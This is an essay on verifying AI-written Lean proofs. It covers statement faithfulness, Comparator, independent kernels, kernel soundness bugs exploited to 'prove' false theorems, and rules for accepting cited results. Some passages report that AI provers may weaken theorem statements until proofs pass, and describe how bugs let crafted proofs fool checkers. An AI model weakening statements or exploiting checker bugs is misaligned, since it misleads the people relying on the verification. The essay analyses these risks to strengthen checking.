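The classification of finite simple groups is a larger case, and it has a proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry. By the theorem, each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized the proof in 24 days. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*,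 by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that in the most substantial case the team had to replace a published argument with a different one.

The finished proof has about 43.1 million lines. The file with the headline statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. A reader who trusts the kernel only needs to check those 5,600 lines. But that is still a lot of specialized code, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups.

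He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If the code for the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list. The theorem as stated would then be false, and no proof of it could exist. The same is true of a wrong definition for any of the 26 sporadic groups, unless the missing group happened to be on the list under another heading.

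This reasoning works only for errors that make the statement too strong. It fails in at least three situations:

- **The list is too generous.** If the definition of an infinite family lets in extra groups, every simple group is still on the list, and the theorem is true but weaker.
- **The condition is too narrow.** If the definition of "simple" leaves out some groups that mathematicians call simple, the theorem covers fewer groups than it should.
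- **The prover can change the statement.** A system that gets stuck can then weaken the theorem until the proof goes through, as may have happened with some of the 21 mismatches in *Paper2Lean*.

The length of the proof is some evidence against the worst errors in the definitions. If a careless definition had let every finite group onto the list, the theorem would have been trivial, and AI agents looking for a proof would probably have found a short one instead of writing 43.1 million lines. The length is not evidence against smaller errors, because the proof would be about as long if the list had just a few extra groups.

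Proving expected facts about a definition tests whether it is correct. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) independently constructed 15 of the sporadic groups and proved that each is simple and how many elements it has. If someone proved in Lean that Tau Ceti's versions are the same groups as Höhn's, a mistake could survive only if both sets of definitions shared it. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, would still need a separate check.

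### From compiling to independent kernels

The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks the less a reader trusts the author. The strictest checks are for "malicious" code, a category that includes AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed.

| Check | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the project in isolation | Missing or failed steps in the theorem's own proof | Gaps in the results it uses |
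| List the axioms | `sorry`s and custom axioms anywhere in the proof | Explicit hypotheses, and code that tampers with Lean |
| Compare with a trusted statement | Extra hypotheses and altered definitions | Errors in the trusted statement |
| Run several kernels | A bug in one kernel | A bug they share, or a flaw in Lean's logic |

A huge project can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, since Lean code can in principle delete files while it compiles. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He refused to make any claims about the proof until it compiled, which it did on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him.

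Comparator handles the third and fourth checks. Someone the reader trusts states the theorem in a challenge file. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the proof to a plain data file and checks that file outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere. The submitted theorem must match the challenge exactly, including every definition it uses. This exposes the explicit hypotheses that `#print axioms` misses, because they make the statement differ from the challenge. It would also catch code that omits a paper's main theorem, as some of the code released in October did, if the challenge states that theorem.

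The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November, shows how well this can work. The code has 17 million lines, but Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted. The statement is that if $\zeta(s) = 0$, $s$ is not $-2(n+1)$ for any natural number $n$, and $s \neq 1$, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. (The $n + 1$ makes the excluded values start at −2, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, the convention that spoils Buzzard's Fermat statement.) Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. A day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

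*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks as they finished. The main theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the full 62-gigabyte export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a newer kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. People could check all this within two days without understanding the proof.

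These checks do not cover a prose proof published alongside the code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid equations does not correspond to its prose proof. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can reliably resolve them in every text. The mismatch does not affect the theorem, since a reader who wants only that result just has to compare its prose statement with the Lean one. But the steps of the prose proof are still sketched leaves for anyone who wants to reuse them.

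### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The proof was invalid, although it contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that the kernel had skipped a check on one part of certain complicated definitions. It could therefore accept an ill-formed expression there, which made it possible to prove any statement.

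Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and a corrected version came out the same day.

While the bug existed, a dishonest author could have passed off any false theorem as proved, even through Comparator, as the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledge. But triggering it required a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel and bypasses the part of Lean that normally checks them first. An honest author writing ordinary proofs would not have hit it by accident. The mistake was also in the kernel's code and not in Lean's underlying logic, so correct proofs stayed correct. (Another kernel bug, which *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had fixed six days earlier, did not affect people who used Comparator.)

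More worryingly, nanoda had also accepted the proof. The version Kumar used had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had fixed a week earlier, and the proof was arranged to exploit both bugs. Two independent kernels protect well against accidents, but less well against an author who knows the weaknesses of both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because part of its code was copied from that kernel.

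The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic, that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a security-focused AI to find further mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The researcher was deliberately looking for bugs, so Paulson's remark may still hold for real proofs.

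The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of bug, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can speed up a long calculation by running compiled code and adding the answer as an axiom. A function for cutting up text gave one answer according to Lean's logic and another when compiled. The two answers contradict each other, and the company used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the mismatch after five days.

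This bug did not affect the kernel, and readers can check whether it could have affected a proof by listing the proof's axioms, because compiled evaluation adds its own axiom. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was compiled with Lean 4.33.1, one of the affected versions, but its axiom list shows that it did not use compiled evaluation.

Lean's developers have since gone beyond patching and added four extra kernels, de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so some of the regress that DeMillo and Lipton complain about remains. A bug in the compiler could also undermine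 con-leche. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate it into the programming language Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

So far the threat seems to come more from people than from AI systems acting on their own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Library size may become the bigger obstacle. De Moura says the current method of exporting a proof for other kernels will not scale to the libraries of over a billion lines that some people propose.

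### Narrowing what people have to read

People still have to read the definitions, however fast the kernel is. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, finds the parts of a project that can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. It starts at the theorem and traces dependencies through statements and definitions. It leaves out anything that appears only inside a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked that proof, and it treats Lean's standard library and Mathlib as trusted.

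This can shorten the reading list enormously. The table gives the average reduction for selected theorems in six projects, with one theorem from each.

| Project | Average reduction | Nodes before and after, for one theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 99% | 309 to 1 |
| Carleson's theorem | 96% | 1,963 to 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94% | 227 to 14 |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 69% | 196 to 94 |
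| Fermat's Last Theorem, six milestones | 60% | 25 to 16 |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | 27% | 9 to 8 |

In the first row, the only remaining node is the theorem's statement, because everything it mentions is in Mathlib. The tool saves little when a theorem depends mostly on definitions, as in the signature project, so people would still have to read the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups.

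Yanahama and Sannai counted nodes but did not measure how long people take to review them, and five difficult definitions could take longer than fifty easy ones. In a partly formalized project, their method would also leave a lemma containing a `sorry` off the reading list if the lemma is used only inside a proof, as it does with any other such lemma. A reader should therefore list the axioms first. Informal leaves written as hypotheses stay on the reading list.

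### How this compares with informal leaves

What remains after full formalization also depends on human judgment, but it differs from informal leaves in ways that make errors easier to find.

| | Sketched leaves | Cited leaves | Statement and definitions | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much there is | Tends to grow with the argument | Tends to grow with the argument | Often a few items, sometimes thousands of lines | A few kernels |
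| Who can check it | Specialists who can follow the proof | Anyone who can compare it with the source, if the source is right | People who know both the subject and Lean | Experts on proof assistants |
| Whether one check serves many proofs | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if the definitions are in a shared library | Yes |
| Whether an author can hide an error | Yes, possibly where nobody can locate it | Yes, by misquoting | Yes, but only in the code that determines the meaning | Only by exploiting a bug |

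The biggest practical difference is that a reviewed statement can be reused. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* reviews the statement of each problem once, then uses Comparator to check every submitted proof against it. By 2 October, five AI systems had a total of 150 accepted proofs for the *Annals* theorems, all checked against the same 50 statements. A mathematician who corrects one of those statements improves the check on every later proof of it, while refereeing a sketched leaf usually helps only with that one argument.

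A shared statement also stops authors from tailoring the theorem to their proof. In July the leaderboard accepted a proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem (every nonabelian finite simple group has an even number of elements). According to the project's page on Reservoir, the benchmark's statement was written independently, using only Mathlib's vocabulary, so the project could not have weakened the theorem without failing the comparison.

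Authors can still hide errors in their own definitions, as the Goldbach example shows, but an obfuscated argument would be difficult to build this way. Barnes and Christiano's recipe needs claims whose truth neither side can determine, but a person who knows the subject can usually tell whether a definition matches its intended meaning by reading it, trying small cases or proving a few expected facts. This is less reassuring when an AI system invents a new object for its theorem, because there is no textbook definition to compare it with.

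If 4% of finished Lean statements are unfaithful, as in *Paper2Lean*, and a review misses one error in six, a headline statement that passes has roughly a 0.7% chance of being wrong, compared with a 33% chance that the 60-node graph contained a false leaf. The comparison is loose because the two error rates come from different kinds of mathematics and the leaf probabilities were only illustrative. It also assumes a statement of ordinary length. With thousands of lines of new definitions, there are many more places where an error could go unnoticed, and a reviewer is more likely to tire before reaching it.

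## Requiring full formalization or accepting cited results

The 60-node graph's author can wait to announce the theorem until the kernel has accepted all twelve leaves, or announce it now and ask readers to accept some leaves because of the results they cite. For deep theorems, the wait used to be years. In 2026, AI systems cut it to weeks or days in several prominent cases, so a project that still relies on citations needs a reason other than the lack of an alternative.

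### The case for requiring full formalization

Wrong proofs are much easier to write than to refute. In 1908, a prize of 100,000 gold marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. The proof that Andrew Wiles presented in June 1993 was also wrong at first. Several mathematicians checked it intensively for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles then spent a year trying to repair it.

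If readers have to find the false step, an author who writes proofs faster than anyone can read them will eventually get a bad one accepted. The number of submissions matters much less when a proof assistant checks the proofs.

Two proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared on 20 November illustrate the difference. Alpöge released his only as Lean code, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would have taken a referee 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by a person in the usual way. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours. Even if they had found none, the draft would still have needed referees, whereas Alpöge's proof did not depend on critics.

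Formal proofs could also help unknown authors. No researcher can verify every result they use, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck" and argues that a formalized result is safe to build on no matter where it appeared.

Anthropic expects authors to routinely publish a formal proof alongside the readable one, and thinks this may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI-written results. Anthropic sells the models that would do this work, but Buzzard, writing on Xena, also expects formalization to make refereeing far less painful. Neither suggests that mathematicians should stop citing published theorems in the meantime.

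The benefit of full formalization is clearest for a result that is public but unsettled. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, which he believed he had fixed, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. An author who wanted to use the theorem had to decide whether to trust it. Quanta Magazine reported that the theorem had been formally verified by 10 November 2026.

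### How far the cost has fallen

In April 2026 Buzzard estimated that a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 2,000 to 3,000 pages, and he could not see a way to formalize all of it by 2029. The run that formalized the full proof began on 7 August, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of AI agents proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. Humans guided the mathematics only through occasional remarks about priorities.

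The first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements from which agents choose what to prove next. Quanta Magazine reports that by November, Anthropic's researchers could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days.

It's harder to say how much this cost. Anthropic puts the output at about six billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Buzzard wondered whether the company had spent more than his own five-year grant of £1 million. Three smaller projects with known costs give a rough idea. Buzzard listed two of them in his April slides, and Lu, Tjoa and Cirac recorded the model fees for their physics library.

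| AI formalization project | Lines of Lean | Cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two research-level lemmas from First Proof | 12,000 | $2,000 | $0.17 |
| A 700-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics | 130,000 | $100,000 | $0.77 |
| A library for tensor networks | 227,000 | $20,206 | $0.09 |

At these rates, the 13.4 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem would cost from $1.2 million to $10 million. Buzzard's estimate of about $200 per textbook page puts the whole proof at only $400,000 to $600,000. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the amount of work per page or line can vary widely.

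Individuals can now afford smaller formalization projects. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which covers all sufficiently large odd numbers in Helfgott's problem. Taylor says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check confidently that an AI had formalized his papers correctly.

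A finished formal proof can also be shortened. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite Alpöge's 17 million lines within five days of their release. One edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable one has 300,000. The compact edition proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

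### The case for accepting citations

Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are favourable examples, because an AI company devoted internal models and staff to them. An ordinary author may need a theorem about objects that Lean's library, Mathlib, doesn't contain. Adding even one definition can be slow. Buzzard gives the example of the Riemannian manifold, a curved space on which one can measure lengths and angles, whose definition took many months of thought, experiment and review to enter Mathlib. If journals accepted only fully formalized work, gaps in the library would hold back some fields, however reliable their mathematics was.

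Somebody also has to maintain a formal proof after it is finished, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib may break old code. Compiling the proof can be slow too, and Anthropic's Fermat code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

In the most extreme case, a Lean project formally proved that the Riemann hypothesis holds up to a height of $10^8$, meaning that it is true of every relevant zero of the zeta function whose imaginary part is at most that large. Researchers had long known this from numerical calculation, and nobody doubted it. According to the project's announcement, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon, the code has 240 million lines and took over 240,000 processor hours to build on a supercomputer, or about 27 years on one processor. A week later Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof for every height. The work needed to formalize a leaf therefore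 depends heavily on the route, and an author may not know in advance whether an easier one exists.

Waiting for full formalization can also delay work that builds on a result. In the unit distance case, the full formalization came 29 days after the conditional theorem, but mathematicians already had strong grounds for believing the result and could build on it in the meantime.

A complete formal proof can also be less informative to a reader than an incomplete prose one. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to Alpöge's argument with help from AI, and the second draft has 265 pages. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and proves none of them outright. As a proof, it is far weaker than the Lean code, but a number theorist can see from it which ideas the argument needs. The guide also lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which cited leaves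 would have shown from the start.

A blueprint can keep the reference on a node even after the kernel has accepted its proof, so readers still know where the result came from.

### Formal code that nobody uses

Some of the sharpest criticism of hasty formalization comes from people who have spent years formalizing mathematics. Ten days after OpenAI's October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* to calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They want almost all mathematics to be formalized eventually, but they argue that code is worth little if nobody uses it, and that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all".

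Their main example is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's theorems on sphere packing. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to produce a formalization before the project's own team had finished. The team found that cleaning up the generated code was not worth the trouble, so it discarded the code and wrote its own version, also with AI. Avigad and colleagues expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value either. They worry that a rush to produce such libraries would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and do damage from which the field could not easily recover.

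Buzzard had sounded more positive in Anthropic's announcement six weeks earlier, where he said that AI formalizations were now robust enough to build on. The two statements are compatible. The Fermat proof has many layers, so the agents clearly could build on their own earlier work, but that doesn't mean people will want to build on it.

Avigad and colleagues' argument applies to theorems that nobody seriously doubts. If a theorem is certainly true, a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it afterwards. They take a different view of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, whose prose proof they call mostly incomprehensible. The Lean proof of that result played a key role because it persuaded people that the result was correct.

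In a proof graph, this is a good reason to accept well-established citations, but not to leave a sketched leaf unchecked. Ugly code that settles whether a doubtful lemma is true is useful even if the author later deletes it. A leaf also has at least one use from the start, in proving the theorem that depends on it.

### The Fermat project's rule for old results

Buzzard's own Fermat project has an unusually explicit rule for accepting results without a Lean proof. A contributor who needs an old theorem can write `knownin1980s` where the proof should go. According to the FLT project's *A tactic for theorems known in the 1980s*, Buzzard allows this under two conditions:

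- He is convinced that he could prove the result on paper using only theorems that were well known before 1990.
- A comment in the code indicates how the proof would go. Ideally the comment gives a precise reference, but in the current phase a short sketch that uses only techniques from the 1980s is enough.

In Lean, `knownin1980s` is an axiom that proves any proposition, so it is as powerful as `sorry`. Its advantage is its separate name, which lets readers tell the two apart in a theorem's axiom list. If the list contains `knownin1980s` but not `sorryAx`, someone has labelled every remaining gap as an old result.

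Readers can't tell from the label which old results the theorem uses, or how many. Lean can't stop a contributor from applying the label to a theorem from last year or to a false one, and only Buzzard's review prevents that. Allowing short sketches adds another risk, because a leaf can then depend on a new argument, given only as a sketch, that connects the literature to the statement the project needs. The false claim about group schemes that Buzzard missed in July came from an AI-written exposition of classic papers, so a cut-off date would not have excluded it.

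The rule is meant to be temporary. Once the project has a proof without any `sorry`, it plans to replace `knownin1980s` with perhaps ten named statements, each with a clear reference to pre-1990 literature. Buzzard hoped to finish both phases by September 2029. His theorem would then have the form "this precise list of results implies Fermat's Last Theorem", which would let a reader compare each statement with its source.

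The project's blueprint doesn't yet make the distinction as clearly. In April Buzzard pointed out that two nodes near the top of the graph were both blue, although the project had to prove one, a theorem of Wiles, and planned to assume the other, a theorem of Barry Mazur from the late 1970s. Anyone reading the colours would have thought that both were waiting for a proof. A separate colour for accepted citations would fix this.

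For the Mazur node, Anthropic's agents later formalized enough of Mazur's work, though not all of it, to rule out certain points on Frey curves for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier Lean project had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem for smaller primes by another method. An author who has to assume a result can similarly state the leaf as weakly as the proof allows. A weaker statement is less likely to be false and may be easier to prove later. But because its wording will differ from the source, someone has to confirm that it follows from the published theorem.

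### Other rules in use

Lu, Tjoa and Cirac had an automated reviewer compare each Lean theorem with the literature and check that its hypotheses were no stronger than those in the cited source. This is the right test for a theorem the project has proved, since an extra hypothesis would make the result narrower than intended. For a cited leaf, which the project assumes without proving, the reviewer needs to check that the hypotheses are no weaker than the source's, because a missing hypothesis would make the leaf stronger than the result established there.

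When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof, they applied four criteria that Buzzard had published on 12 November, covering the formal statement, the compilation, the match between the two and possible flaws in Lean. A theorem that depends on cited, unformalized results would fail these criteria if its author presented it as unconditional. But the criteria would work equally well for a challenge file that states the conditional theorem, with each cited result as a hypothesis. People would then have to vet the hypotheses as well as the conclusion.

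Alex Kontorovich, who edited the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, told the Simons Foundation that a journal asks whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean can't help with the second question. Lean will certify even a trivial statement such as 17 + 18 = 35. A journal that receives a partly formalized paper therefore still needs referees, but they can skip the formal proofs and spend their time on the parts Lean hasn't checked and on whether the result matters.

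### What should decide a leaf's treatment

No single property separates safe leaves from dangerous ones, and a leaf can look good by one standard and bad by another. Six questions seem most useful for judging one.

| Question | Reason to accept the leaf for now | Reason to formalize it early |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the proof, and when? | Other people, long before the project | The project's own author or AI system |
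| How widely have others used the result? | In many papers, at the same level of generality | Rarely, or only in special cases |
| Does a formal statement match the source? | Yes, and an independent reader has compared them | The author adapted the statement to fit the proof |
| Has anyone tried to refute it? | Yes, including extreme cases | No, or the objects are too abstract to test |
| How many other leaves are there? | A few | Dozens |
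| What depends on the theorem? | Little that would be hard to revise | Later proofs, or decisions that are hard to reverse |

Checking that a leaf matches its source should come first, because a theorem's track record supports only the published statement. The check also takes little effort, and a leaf that exists only in prose can't pass it until somebody writes it in Lean.

The more leaves a proof cites, the more reliable each one has to be. Suppose an author wants at most a 1% chance that any of nine cited leaves is false. The risks can add up, so each leaf should have no more than about a 0.11% chance of being false. The new theorem in the earlier example, with a 5% chance of being false and a 10% chance that each use exposes an error, would need 37 successful uses to reach that standard. If each use would expose an error only 1% of the time, which may be closer to the truth for a lemma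 like Voevodsky's, it would need 384 successful uses, which few recent results have.

Citation counts alone will therefore rarely justify accepting a recent theorem unchecked if the author wants to present the conclusion as nearly certain. An author who needs less certainty can still publish the conclusion as a theorem conditional on the recent result.

### Which of the twelve leaves to formalize first

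For the 60-node graph, these questions suggest doing the work in the following order:

1. Compare the nine cited leaves with their sources, and try to refute all twelve leaves at extreme cases.
2. Formalize the three sketched leaves.
3. Formalize any cited leaf that is recent or that few people have used.
4. Formalize the old and heavily used results last, and list them as conditions of the theorem until then.

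The comparison comes first because it would catch the error in $L_7$, the cited leaf whose Lean statement omits a hypothesis of the original result. Proving the sketched leaves would not reveal this error.

The sketched leaves are worth formalizing before the cited ones because they are more likely to be false and usually cheaper to prove. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, a sketched leaf has a 10% chance of being false and a cited leaf a 1% chance, so the cited leaf should go first only if it costs less than a tenth as much. At Buzzard's April prices, a research-level lemma cost about $1,000, while a 150-page paper like Mazur's would cost about $30,000 at the textbook rate, and probably more because of its difficult definitions. Spending on the sketched leaf would therefore remove about 300 times as much doubt per dollar. This estimate could be far off, but it would have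 to be more than 300 times too high to reverse the order.

The author should probably begin with whichever of the three sketched leaves took the most attempts to write, since repeated rewriting can select for a version that merely looks convincing. If they seem equally doubtful, it is best to start with the leaf that supports the most other nodes. The headline theorem needs all three, but an error in a heavily used leaf would undo more work. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac found that the corrections that took the most work came from an unintended hypothesis that entered early, because many later lemmas depended on it.

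Formalizing a sketched leaf may also reveal citations that its prose left out. If each of the three sketched leaves needs two more published theorems, six cited leaves will replace them. That is still an improvement under the same probabilities, since the six cited leaves add at most a 6% risk, compared with at most 30% for the three sketched ones. But the new leaves also need to be compared with their sources, and the author should report fifteen remaining citations instead of nine.

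If much depends on the theorem, an author who has the resources to formalize the old results too should do so. Formalizing them removes a small remaining risk, and nobody has to compare the nine statements with their sources again. For an ordinary research paper, it seems reasonable to stop after the third step and state the conditions openly.

### When the theorem supports a claim about an AI system

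The answer changes somewhat if the theorem is part of an argument that an AI system is safe. Such an argument also assumes that the mathematical model describes the real system, which no kernel can check. The closest evidence comes from physics, where Lu, Tjoa and Cirac had the same difficulty. Their agents first proved a theorem under an extra condition that most of the relevant physical states don't satisfy. At another point they compared quantum states in the limit of infinitely long chains, although the theorem concerns every finite length. The agents found the correct approach only after the physicists told them that the problem was the definition.

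A similar slip in a safety argument could produce a valid theorem about a system nobody will deploy. Fully formalizing the mathematics would not reduce that risk, so the argument should state the premise connecting the model to the real system as an explicit condition that people can dispute.

The case for accepting sketched leaves is also weaker here. If the system under evaluation or a similar model wrote them, the people relying on the argument would be trusting the system's unchecked reasoning to decide whether to trust the system. Old theorems from the literature don't have this problem, as long as someone other than the system has checked their statements against the sources.
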